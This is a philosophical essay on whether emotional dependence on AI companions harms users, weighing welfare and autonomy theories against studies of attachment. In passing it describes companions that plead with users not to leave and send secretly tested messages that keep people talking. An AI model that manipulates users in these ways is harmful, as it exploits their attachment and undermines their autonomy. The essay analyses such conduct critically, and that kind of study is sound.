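Chloe doesn't know about the secret testing. If she learns about it, she might decide that her happy year was a sham, or that it was a happy year all the same. Sumner thinks there is no right way to react in such cases, so the theory has the odd consequence that whether the year went well for Chloe depends on a judgement she hasn't made yet. Petersen objects that the theory doesn't make clear which later judgement has authority, since Chloe could be furious in March and have stopped caring by June.

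Petersen also asks what the theory implies about misery. A stranger points a gun at someone, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, so the victim's terror rested on a false belief. On Sumner's theory, we apparently can't say that those ten seconds went badly for the victim, which is hard to believe. Similarly, if a companion pleads with a user not to leave, the user's distress would be bad for them even if it depended on taking the plea seriously. False beliefs may give us a reason to discount someone's happiness but not their suffering.

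Sumner also holds that nothing can make our lives better or worse unless it affects our experience. On this view, if Ben has gradually lost the capacity to make friends but never notices any effect, he is no worse off. On Feinberg's account of welfare interests, the loss would be a setback even if he never noticed it.

Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism. Applied to Ben, they would mean that once he is informed and autonomous, nobody can tell him he is wrong about his own welfare. His sister could give him more facts, but if they didn't change his mind, she would have to concede. Even then, he might have been happier without the companion, and that happiness might have been just as authentic.

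### Two claims about endorsement

On objective list theories, Ben can be missing something even if he is happy and has what he wants. Friendship is usually on the list, along with goods such as knowledge. Some philosophers explain the list by saying that these things perfect human nature, while others think each item is good in its own way. Ana has friends and work she likes, and her companion hasn't led her to lose either. Ben has no friends, which on these theories makes his life worse whether or not he minds. If the companion is the reason he has none, it is bad for him in that respect.

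People often object that such theories are elitist, because they imply that something can be good for us even if we neither want nor enjoy it. Many philosophers have responded by adding a condition. Ronald Dworkin defended an influential version in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), now known as the endorsement constraint. It is easy to confuse with a different claim:

- **Endorsement is necessary:** nothing is good for a person unless they endorse it.
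- **Endorsement is sufficient:** whatever a person endorses is good for them.

Dworkin held only that endorsement is necessary for something to improve a person's life. On this view, if Ben's sister drags him to a dinner that he resents and never comes to value, the dinner does not improve his life. That is a reason not to drag him, but it has no bearing on whether his evenings at home with the companion are good for him.

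Dworkin also thought that people can be wrong about what makes their lives go well. He distinguished things that are good for us only because we want them, such as sailing well, from things we would be mistaken not to want, such as being close to our children. This distinction would make little sense if endorsing something were enough to make it good for us.

The defender could claim less than that endorsement is sufficient, since the second premise is only that what a person endorses on reflection is not bad for them. But the reason for thinking that endorsement is necessary doesn't support even this weaker claim. It is plausible that a good we don't care about at all does us no good, but much less plausible that something bad stops being bad once we accept it. A heavy drinker who has thought carefully about his drinking and approves of it can still be ruining his life.

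The endorsement constraint also doesn't rule out comparing Ben's life with the one he might have had. Suppose that without the companion he would have gone back to his friends and been glad of them. He would then have endorsed those friendships, so they would have been good for him, and he is worse off without them even if he doesn't miss them now.

### What the bond lacks

Critics of AI friendship often begin by pointing out that the software doesn't care about the user, and Ana and Ben would agree. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection to robot pets such as Sony's AIBO. He argued that owners can benefit significantly from such a pet only if they systematically delude themselves about their relationship with it, and that in doing so they fail in a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately.

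Ana and Ben seem to be counterexamples, because they get comfort from their companions without any settled delusion. They may forget for a while that nobody is there, much as people do when they cry at films. Even if they fail in a duty to themselves, that moral failing doesn't necessarily make their lives go worse for them.

Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, ask whether a user can be a friend to a companion, instead of whether the companion can be a friend to the user. Their argument runs as follows:

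1. Being someone's friend involves caring about their good for its own sake.
2. It makes sense to care about something in this way only if it has a good of its own.
3. A tool has no good of its own, because what counts as good for it depends on our purposes.
4. An AI companion is a tool.
5. So it makes no sense to be a friend to an AI companion.

They explain the third step by comparing a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car only because a car is for driving, whereas cyanide is bad for a camel whatever anyone wants to use the camel for. They use the same distinction to answer the roboticist Kate Darling, who compares our relationships with robots to those we have with pets. A dog may not love its owner as a person would, but it has a life that can go well or badly, so the owner can care about it for its own sake.

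A user might reply that they love the character, not the software that makes it possible. Lott and Hasselberger answer with an imaginary chatbot, Lamentbot, which plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made the character cheerful, the chatbot would be broken. The character has its feelings because those feelings are useful to us, and Lott and Hasselberger think the same is true of a Replika that is always glad to see its user. When Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay in 2023, many users were distraught. In Lott and Hasselberger's view, it made sense for users to be upset about what they had lost, but not to worry that the chatbot was suffering.

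This objection is stronger when the user knows what the companion is, whereas most objections to AI companions are weaker. Lott and Hasselberger accept that someone who mistakenly thinks a chatbot can be happy could intelligibly care about it for its own sake. Ana and Ben don't make that mistake, so they can't explain their devotion that way.

John Danaher replies to the critics in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). We can't inspect our human friends' feelings, so we rely on how they behave. Danaher argues that if a robot consistently behaved as a good friend does, we would have the same kind of grounds for calling it a friend. This answers the objection that robots can't care about us better than it answers Lott and Hasselberger's argument. It could also be extended to theirs if behaving as though things matter to you is good evidence that you have a good of your own.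 But that wouldn't help Ben much, because he doesn't believe that anything matters to his companion.

Danaher has a second argument that suits these users better. Aristotle distinguished the highest kind of friendship, in which friends value each other's character, from friendships based on usefulness or pleasure. Even if robots can't be friends of the highest kind, Danaher thinks they can fill some of the other roles and complement our friendships with people. Ana could accept all of Lott and Hasselberger's argument and still say that her companion does this for her.

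In *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, Symons and Sanwoolu argue that the missing value comes from obligations. Relationships give us companionship, support and entertainment, but in principle we could get these in other ways. We can't get the value that comes from what people in a particular relationship owe each other in any other way. If a child forgets her lunch, her father may bring it to school for her without dividing it among all the hungry children there. He has a special duty to feed his own child, and if he felt no such duty, he would hardly be a father to her.

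Symons and Sanwoolu give two reasons why AI systems can't take part in such relationships. One is that human attention is limited, so giving it to one person means withholding it from others. In the film *Her*, Theodore discovers that Samantha, the AI he loves, is talking to thousands of other people at once. Symons and Sanwoolu point out that even a man who fakes commitment spends time he could have spent elsewhere, and may end up meaning it, whereas an AI gives up nothing and so has no commitment to fake.

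Their other reason is that machine learning systems optimise a single number, whereas people can weigh different kinds of value, such as loyalty to a friend against fairness to everyone. This is less convincing, because training a model with a single number doesn't mean the trained model must reduce every consideration to one scale when it responds to someone.

The point about obligations holds without it. Ben's companion can't let him down as a friend can, because it never made a commitment to him, and he owes it nothing in return. Monti and colleagues think that inviting emotional involvement where reciprocity is structurally impossible risks dehumanising the user. Lott and Hasselberger suggest that part of the loss is practice, since real friends need our patience and forgiveness and we become better at giving them. Some users would say they wanted a relationship with no demands.

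### A lesser good or a harm

If these critics are right that the bond lacks something friendship has, then it is worth less than friendship, but it doesn't follow that the bond is bad for anyone. Ben's companion could be worth less than his old friendships and still leave him better off than he would have been alone.

Ana has both a companion and friends, so she loses nothing if the companion is a poor substitute for a friend. Without a companion, Dev would probably be alone. Symons and Sanwoolu themselves accept that people who can't overcome their isolation "will likely be better off" with artificial companions. Only Ben may have given up the greater good of friendship for the lesser good of a companion.

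A critic could go further and say that devotion to something that can't benefit from it is in itself bad for a person. But we don't usually think this about devotion to other things. Lott and Hasselberger accept that a collector can reasonably love a classic car for its beauty or its place in history. A collector who spends every Sunday polishing one may be missing out on something better, but the polishing isn't in itself bad for them.

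Lott and Hasselberger think that AI companions may harm people by encouraging a self-centred idea of relationships, which could leave them less able to love others and make sacrifices for them. On most theories of well-being, this would be a harm. However, it is a prediction about what happens to users, and an argument about the meaning of friendship can't establish it.

The psychologist Paul Bloom has defended artificial empathy and has also worried about its effects. *In Praise of Empathic AI* (2024), by Michael Inzlicht, Bloom and two colleagues, argues that AI systems can express empathy without getting tired or playing favourites, and that people can benefit from this even though the systems feel nothing. This fits the idea that such comfort is a lesser good, but still worth having.

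In a *New Yorker* essay the following year, Bloom worried about what people would lose if AI cured their loneliness. Loneliness is unpleasant, but like hunger it pushes us to meet a need. It can also make us notice that we have become dull or difficult company. Someone with a companion that always seems interested and takes their side may never notice. Bloom did not think this was a reason to withhold AI companions from people who are old, isolated and unlikely to find anyone else.

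A hedonist and a list theorist could both accept Bloom's worry, because it concerns the effects of loneliness and doesn't assume that loneliness is good in itself. They would disagree about a pill that Symons and Sanwoolu imagine, which removes the need for human company altogether. A list theorist would say that someone who took it and lived contentedly alone had lost something important, while a hedonist would agree only if the person had missed out on pleasure.

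Ben's companion may work a little like this pill. By easing his loneliness, it may have removed his main reason to phone his friends. Dev can do very little about his loneliness, so he has much less to lose by being rid of it.

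## What studies find about users who become attached

Ben's companion may have eased his loneliness enough that he stopped phoning his friends, but Ben is an invented example. Researchers have begun to test what happens to real people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment so far. The researchers, working mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged people to form a relationship with it, and followed the participants for a month.

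### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the national population on age, gender and race, and asked them to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About nine in ten of those who started finished. Everyone used the same language model, but the researchers varied its manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to shift its replies in a chosen direction.

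At a setting of +1, which added the whole vector, the chatbot joked, described feelings and experiences of its own, and acted as though it was invested in the user. At −1, which subtracted the vector, it was cold and formal. There were five settings, including 0 for the unaltered model. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed personal and emotional topics or British policy debates, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

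The table compares the positive settings, which they call relationship-seeking, with the negative ones, which they call relationship-avoiding.

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for relationship-seeking |
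| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for relationship-seeking |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only at the start and end |

People became more attached to the friendlier chatbots while finding them less engaging over time. They also came to find the cold chatbots more engaging, and the two changes contributed about equally to narrowing the gap in engagement.

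Participants' behaviour also provided some evidence. At the end of the month, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% chose to. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had only one conversation, and their odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, so politeness probably doesn't explain all of the goodbyes. But people said goodbye about as often to relationship-avoiding chatbots as to relationship-seeking ones.

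Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because a chatbot that claims a whole inner life puts people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model scored +0.28. The setting that produced the most attachment was therefore also the closest of the five to ordinary commercial models.

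They suspect that companies made their models this friendly by training them on what people prefer in single conversations, when a friendly manner is most appealing. If so, a company could make a product that encourages attachment without intending to. Chloe's company did intend to, but its companion could be much the same as one from a company that didn't.

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. The researchers combined these into two scores, for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking chatbots made no detectable difference to either. The estimates were 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and +0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large average effect in either direction very unlikely. People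 felt slightly better straight after talking to a friendlier chatbot, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit also faded.

People who spent the month discussing their emotional lives finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only a single conversation, the policy group had improved and the emotional group was no worse off. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe the result as a possible missed benefit rather than a direct harm. They are cautious about it because they did not assign people to the two trials at random.

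As with Ben's four scores, the result depends on the baseline. The emotional conversations look harmful compared with a month of arguing about policy, but harmless compared with a month of almost no AI use. The main health result compares friendly chatbots with unfriendly ones, so it is relevant to whether a company should make its companion warmer, but provides little evidence about whether Ben should have one.

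### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to get or keep it). The two normally go together, but with drugs and gambling, people can keep wanting something even as they enjoy it less and less. Kirk and colleagues think a mild version of this happened in their trial.

The researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell. Both rose for 45% and fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call signs of "dependency formation".

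The 23% includes people who used relationship-avoiding chatbots. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead, about one extra person showed the pattern. When the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional topics, which is closer to how people use companions, it was about one extra person in every 11. Most of the people in the 23% would probably have shown the pattern whichever chatbot they had.

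The distinction between wanting and liking matters for these users because people often judge how good something is for them by how much they would mind losing it. Suppose Ana dreads the thought of an evening without her companion and concludes that it must be doing her a lot of good. Her reasoning is sensible as long as how much she wants the companion depends on how much she likes it. If it no longer does, her dread mostly shows how strong the habit is. She could sincerely say that the bond is good for her and still overestimate how much good it does.

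A hedonist would add that Ana is getting less pleasure than before, whatever she wants. Someone who accepts a desire theory might be reminded of Parfit's example of a drug that causes a daily craving. A gap between wanting and liking removes one reason to think the bond is good for Ana, but it doesn't show that the bond is bad for her. She may have other reasons to think it good, such as sleeping better since she started using the companion.

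An obvious reply is that novelty fades in healthy human relationships too. After twenty years of marriage, people may find each other's conversation less exciting than they did at first and yet be far more distressed at the thought of parting, but nobody would call them addicted to each other.

Kirk and colleagues accept the comparison but think it fails because, in a good relationship, the excitement gives way to mutual understanding and support. In their trial, participants became sadder about losing the chatbot even as their feeling of being understood fell by about 1.7 points a week. That feeling fell faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots.

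This is a good answer for the average participant, but I would not expect much understanding to develop from short daily chats, on topics from a menu, with a chatbot the participant didn't choose.

 

The trial's measure of wanting, how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over, is also questionable. It rose mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, and people can feel sad on the last day of a course even if it had become a little dull. The trial therefore gives us a reason to look for a gap between wanting and liking in dependent users, but it doesn't show that they have one. Ben calls his companion the best part of his life, which sounds like liking. Chloe is more likely to have such a gap, because messages that keep people from logging off could increase wanting without increasing liking.

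Hwang and colleagues found some evidence that an assigned chatbot can stand in for a companion that someone has chosen and named, at least for people who already have companions. They asked 110 such people to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants' views of the chatbot had begun to converge with their views of their own companions.

### Loneliness after an hour, a month and a year

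The best evidence that companions help comes from short experiments. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured people's loneliness before and after a single session. Some participants talked to an AI companion, while others talked to a person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. In another experiment, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week.

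The researchers then looked for an explanation by comparing a companion with an unempathetic assistant and a very limited chatbot. Feeling heard seemed to matter more than the chatbot's conversational skill. People also expected less relief than they got, so some lonely people may avoid companions that would help them at least temporarily.

These results are most encouraging for Dev. He has little chance of human company, so his realistic alternatives are things like YouTube, and the companion did better than those. Ben, however, has old friends he could phone. In his 2026 review, De Freitas describes a study in which texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer. The comparison was not entirely fair, since the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Still, if even a stranger would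 help Ben more than a companion, an old friend might help him more still.

In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?*, De Freitas said that a short daily conversation with a companion reduces loneliness "at least temporarily". He also said that emotional attachment is not in itself a problem, though it makes people vulnerable to problems such as grief when an update changes the companion.

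The evidence is less clear over a month. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers work at MIT and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

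By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less. We can't conclude much from either change, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could have caused both.

After adjusting for time spent, people randomly assigned to the engaging voice became less emotionally dependent than those assigned to type, by 0.11 on a five-point scale. People assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but also less dependent, by 0.06. These differences are small, and they weakened or disappeared among people who used the chatbot more. Still, they are evidence against the idea that people depend more on a chatbot the more human and intimate it is.

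Critics most often cite the finding that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the researchers did not assign anyone to spend longer, so the finding doesn't establish that longer use caused these differences. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week, for example, might have felt lonelier and chatted more because of the move.

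Very few of these participants resembled our four users. They averaged about five minutes of use a day, and after the first week their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45, where 1 is the lowest possible. Almost three-quarters had never used a companion chatbot. Those who had used one finished the month more dependent than the others.

The year-long survey of Character.AI users, *Living with AI Companions*, comes closer to Ben's situation. The links it found, between heavier chatbot use and time spent with people and between that time and well-being, were both modest. On standardised scales, where each variable's standard deviation counts as 1, the first was −0.17 and the second about 0.14. Multiplying them gives the part of the effect that ran through human contact:

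−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

So a person whose use was one standard deviation more intensive would have well-being about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower by this route. This average effect is very small, but the effect could still be large for a few people who, like Ben, have let almost all their friendships go.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey. They could not check whether people had started seeing less of their friends before they turned to the chatbot. They also lost 63% of their original 1,182 participants, mostly because people had left the recruitment website. Those who came back had started out with lower well-being, and the researchers adjusted for this and the other differences they could measure.

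*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises work by Yuan and colleagues on changes in what people write online. They found that several kinds of distressed language increased among companion users in a comparison designed to imitate an experiment. The same users also described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations.

These findings could all be true at once. A companion may relieve Ben's loneliness each evening and also make him less likely to arrange to see anyone at the weekend. After a year he could be lonelier than he would have been without it, even if every conversation helped. Some support for this comes from the experiment in which a longer break from AI assistants left ChatGPT users slightly less lonely. Because participants were randomly assigned, the result is better evidence of cause than any correlation with heavy use, but few of them were using AI for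 company.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews evidence that heavy, emotionally dependent use is most likely to worsen loneliness in people who already lack human support. Both Ben and Dev fit that description. In Ben's case, the likely explanation is that the companion displaces people. Dev has few people in his life to displace, so he may be using the companion heavily because he is lonely. Ana sees her friends as often as ever, so displacement gives little reason for concern in her case.

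### What attached users say

Interviews reach people who are much more like our four users, although there are few of them and they are not a random sample.

For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI companions. Many described large benefits. One woman first modelled her companion on a violent former partner, then gradually reshaped it into someone who guided her. She said this made her calmer at work. Another participant got on better with their human partner after using the AI to relieve stress.

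Eight of the 30 said that relying on the AI had reduced their motivation to see friends and family. One of them now sends photographs of beautiful scenery to her companion before anyone else. Another, whose therapist had suggested that she try talking to an AI, said that she had become more selfish and that her partner, her friends and the therapist had all noticed a change for the worse.

Pang and colleagues explain the mixed outcomes by saying that a companion amplifies whatever the user brings to it, encouraging recovery in someone who is recovering and avoidance in someone who avoids people. This is plausible but hard to test with interviews, because any outcome can be traced back to something that was already true of the person.

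An effect can be hard to classify as a benefit or a harm. One interviewee said proudly, "I no longer need to rely on any men or friends", which Pang and colleagues report as empowerment. She is also one of the eight whose motivation to see people had fallen. Whether she has gained independence or lost something valuable depends on which theory of well-being we accept, so further interviews would not settle it.

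For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Most thought the relationship had been good for them overall, mentioning comfort, confidence and learning to talk about their feelings. One man said his companion had helped his anxiety so much that he had stopped taking medication and left therapy. He counted this as a benefit, but Chen and Hiniker worry about people ending treatment without consulting a therapist.

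Some of the same people described serious problems. One woman skipped classes and stopped studying for exams so that she could talk to her companion. Others became less interested in human partners, and four of the 16 wondered or believed that they might one day share a reality with their companion, in this life or after death. That last finding suggests that knowing a companion is software may not settle whether a user is deceived.

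The effects could also change over time. One woman stopped joining calls with her friends and spent every evening texting her companion. She later said the confidence she gained helped her make many good friends when she started college, and she ended the relationship with the companion because it lacked depth. A researcher would probably have recorded displacement during those evenings and a benefit once she was at college. Ben's sister can hope he is in the first stage of a similar change, but that becomes less likely after several years.

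Seven of the 16 had broken up with their companions, and five of them had gone back. Going back is weak evidence that they valued the bond. One woman who returned said that being apart from her companion for a few days felt "like taking drugs". Another participant, who was trying to use her companion less, said of the bond, "I know it's bad. I feel a lot of guilt." She depends on her companion without endorsing that dependence, so the argument defending our four users does not apply to her.

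Researchers can check what people say in interviews against their conversations with AI companions. *From Reliance to Overreliance* studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, leaving out pure role-play. It defines emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy. About 72 of the conversations contained at least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance, but only about 12 contained visible harm, which the researchers looked for separately.

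This supports Ana's view that someone can rely heavily on a companion without suffering for it. But the 12 may be an undercount. A conversation reveals harm only if the user mentions or shows it, and Ben might never tell his companion that his friends have stopped calling. Chloe couldn't mention the secret testing because she doesn't know about it.

### Counting attached users

Using AI for company is fairly common. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, 33% had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users used general-purpose assistants. *From Reliance to Overreliance* cites American surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Chen and Hiniker cite a survey of Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, in which 15%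 regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.

Far fewer people seem to be strongly attached. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week, according to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts weekly users at more than 800 million, so the estimate comes to at least 1.2 million people.

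OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* distinguishes healthy engagement from "emotional reliance", meaning worrying patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. This definition counts attachment only when the person loses something by it, so it might cover Ben but not Ana or Chloe. The 0.15% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people depend on ChatGPT contentedly.

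None of these studies measures whether people, on reflection, approve of their own dependence. Researchers can use interviews to distinguish contented users from regretful ones, but people who volunteer from a community that celebrates AI romance are more likely than most to value it.

Averages could hide the difference completely. Suppose that of 100 dependent users, 60 regret it and are 5 points worse off on some scale of well-being, while 40 endorse it and are 5 points better off. The average effect is then a loss of 1 point:

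(60 × −5 + 40 × 5) / 100 = −1

A researcher who saw only the average would report that dependence slightly lowers well-being, but that would be false for all 40 people who endorse it. Endorsers could instead be doing worse than they think.

To find out, researchers would have to measure users' dependence and their approval of it separately, tell users how companies build and profit from the bond, ask again whether they approve, and then follow them for several years. The experiments described here lasted four weeks at most, and the longest survey lasted about a year, whereas Ben's invented scores covered five years. Researchers would also need to vary the companion at random, for example by removing engagement optimisation for half of the users. Companies are best placed to do this because they already run such tests to find out what keeps people talking.

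## Autonomy: when an endorsement is the user's own

A study that measured Ana's approval of her dependence would not show whether the approval was her own. People can approve of something because someone has misled them or worn them down. Autonomy means governing one's life by values and choices that are one's own, and philosophers disagree about what makes them so. Some consider only the person's present attitudes, while others also consider how those attitudes arose or how much power other people have over the person. The defender needs Ana's approval to be her own, because otherwise it is a poor guide to what is good for her and can hardly amount to consent.

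### The willing addict

People have desires about their desires. A smoker, for example, may wish that his craving would not move him to smoke. Harry Frankfurt built an account of freedom on this fact in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). On this account, a desire is a person's own if they want, on reflection, to be moved by it.

Frankfurt imagined an unwilling drug addict who hates his craving and struggles against it, so when he takes the drug, he gives in to a force he doesn't accept as his own. He also imagined a willing addict, whose craving is equally irresistible but who is delighted with it and would try to revive it if it faded.

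According to Frankfurt, the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on. But his will is not free, because the craving would have moved him whether or not he wanted it to. John Locke gave a similar example in the seventeenth century. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. The man wakes to find a person he has longed to see, and he gladly stays, though he couldn't have left.

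Ana wants to talk to her companion in the evenings, and she is content to be someone who acts on that desire. Talking to it is therefore her own doing, in Frankfurt's sense. But she may lack the ability to stop if she changed her mind. Emotional dependence makes a companion very hard to give up, but not impossible, so she has probably lost only part of that ability.

Whether this counts against her autonomy depends on why she would find it hard to stop. In later work, Frankfurt argued that love also limits what we can bring ourselves to do. A mother may be unable to abandon her child, but she does not see this as a defeat, because she is wholeheartedly committed to caring about the child. If she stopped caring, she could leave, whereas an addict who came to hate his drug would still take it.

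Suppose Ana decides in March that she would rather spend her evenings doing something else. If she could stop after a few sad weeks, her dependence is like love, and it has not reduced her autonomy. If she would keep logging on against her own judgement, she has already lost some control over her life, even though she has had no occasion to notice or regret it.

Ana can't tell which of these is true by asking herself whether she is content. It would be a bad sign if she wanted the companion more and more while enjoying it less, as some participants did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. She would learn more from trying to stop, but only if she had really changed her mind. Someone who gives up a companion for a week to prove a point may go back because she still wants it.

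Gary Watson raised a different problem for Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975). A desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it isn't clear why it should have special authority in determining what the person really wants. Ana might have come to approve of her dependence as thoughtlessly as some people take up smoking. Frankfurt eventually answered that the person must be wholehearted, with no reservations and no wish to change. Ana may well be wholehearted, but so might someone whose bond with a companion had led them to approve of that bond.

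### When love counts as an addiction

Ana's attachment might resemble love or addiction, and some philosophers think love can itself be an addiction. *Addicted to Love* (2017), by Brian Earp, Olga Wudarczyk, Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu, describes two views of when it is. On the narrow view, only the most extreme and harmful forms of love are addictions. On the broad view, even ordinary attachment lies on a spectrum with addiction because it involves similar brain chemistry, so anyone in love is at least slightly addicted.

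They think we can decide whom to help without choosing between these views, because the reason to offer treatment is that someone's love is damaging their life, not that it is intense. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual doesn't list love addiction as a disorder, and few people think a newly engaged couple need treatment because they can't stop thinking about each other.

*If I Could Just Stop Loving You* (2013), an earlier paper by Earp, Wudarczyk, Savulescu and Anders Sandberg, proposes stricter conditions for using drugs that might one day help people fall out of love. The love should be clearly harmful, and the person should want the treatment. The treatment should help them pursue their considered goals when their feelings conflict with those goals, and they should need that help. Ana doesn't meet these conditions. The woman who told Chen and Hiniker she felt guilty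 about her companion and was trying to use it less comes closer.

A similar standard seems right for AI companions. Fröbel, Louis and Kenning worry in *On the Dark Side of AI Companions* about use that is excessive and unregulated and that jeopardises the user's well-being. Those would be reasons for concern about a human relationship too. If Ana's friends wouldn't worry about her texting a boyfriend every evening, they need a further reason to call the same habit a disorder when she texts an AI companion.

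One possible reason is that the benefit to a loved one sometimes justifies the losses that love brings. A man who gives up his career to nurse his sick wife loses a great deal, but she benefits. Ben may give up his friendships for his companion, but on Lott and Hasselberger's view the companion is not someone who can benefit. This makes Ben's losses harder to justify, but it doesn't show that he has less control over his behaviour than the husband has.

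### How Chloe's attachment grew

Frankfurt thought that if a person identifies with the desires they act on, it doesn't matter how they came to have those desires. This is hard to accept in Chloe's case. She is as content as Ana, but her attachment grew through messages the company had secretly tested.

John Christman takes this history into account. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. Their reflection must also be minimally rational and free from self-deception and inhibiting factors. His later version, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), requires that the person not feel alienated from the desire when they reflect on how it arose. Alienation is stronger than disapproval because it involves wanting to disown the desire or be rid of it.

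To apply the test to Chloe, we have to imagine telling her about the secret testing. She might be furious with the company and still want her companion, just as a couple who learn that a friend lied to get them both to the dinner where they met may resent the lie without wanting to end their marriage. If Chloe reacted like that, her attachment would pass Christman's test, even though she rejected the company's methods. It would fail if she felt that the attachment was something the company had done to her.

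The comparison with the couple is imperfect because their friend stopped interfering after dinner, while Chloe's company may still be sending the messages. If it is, she would also have to consider whether she accepts their continuing influence, and she could hardly reflect freely on that while the messages kept arriving.

Christman's test has an advantage over Sumner's theory of welfare, on which Chloe's happiness seemed to depend on a judgement she had not yet made. Christman's test depends on how she would respond under a variety of conditions, so a single angry reaction in March wouldn't settle whether her attachment was autonomous. The drawback is that nobody may know whether it was autonomous until someone tells her.

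A study by Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, comes close to telling her. For a month, 22 adults talked to a companion called Day, which followed conversational strategies they didn't know about at first. Under some strategies, Day persistently asked for more about their feelings, and under others it abruptly changed the subject. The researchers then showed participants Day's instructions, its goals for each conversation and the profiles it had built of them. Some participants felt empowered by this, while others felt disenchanted.

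This suggests we can't assume either that Chloe would object or that she wouldn't. It is weak evidence about what dependent users would do, because the participants had joined a study and had known Day for only a month. The researchers also hadn't chosen Day's strategies by testing which ones stopped people from leaving.

The company put Chloe's autonomy at risk, however she reacted. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. Graff writes about social media, where an algorithm that rewards clicks may lead people to act on reasons that have little to do with their wider commitments and plans. The same could be true of messages that keep Chloe talking at midnight when she had planned to get up early. On this view, the company wronged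 her if it could foresee the risk, even if she turned out not to mind.

### False beliefs and make-believe

Chloe's ignorance might also reduce her autonomy directly, whatever she would say about it later. Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, gives two tests for when false beliefs or ignorance reduce someone's autonomy.

- **Intention test:** the person needs accurate beliefs about the matter for their choice to fit their intention.
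- **Materiality test:** a reasonable person in their position would take the matter into account when deciding.

Under the intention test, someone who boards a train to Cambridge believing it is going to Oxford has made a flawed choice, because boarding that train doesn't fit what they are trying to do. If they also wrongly believe that an Oxford train goes on to Manchester, that mistake doesn't matter, since they are getting off at Oxford anyway. The materiality test comes from medical law, where it determines what doctors have to tell their patients.

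Marchegiani applies both tests to people who mistake a chatbot for a human. In one example, a user is patient and polite with a customer service chatbot because she doesn't want to hurt anyone's feelings. She can't be doing what she intends, since there are no feelings to hurt. Marchegiani also cites an experiment in which chatbots sold as much as experienced staff until customers were told they were dealing with a chatbot, which cut sales by about 80%.

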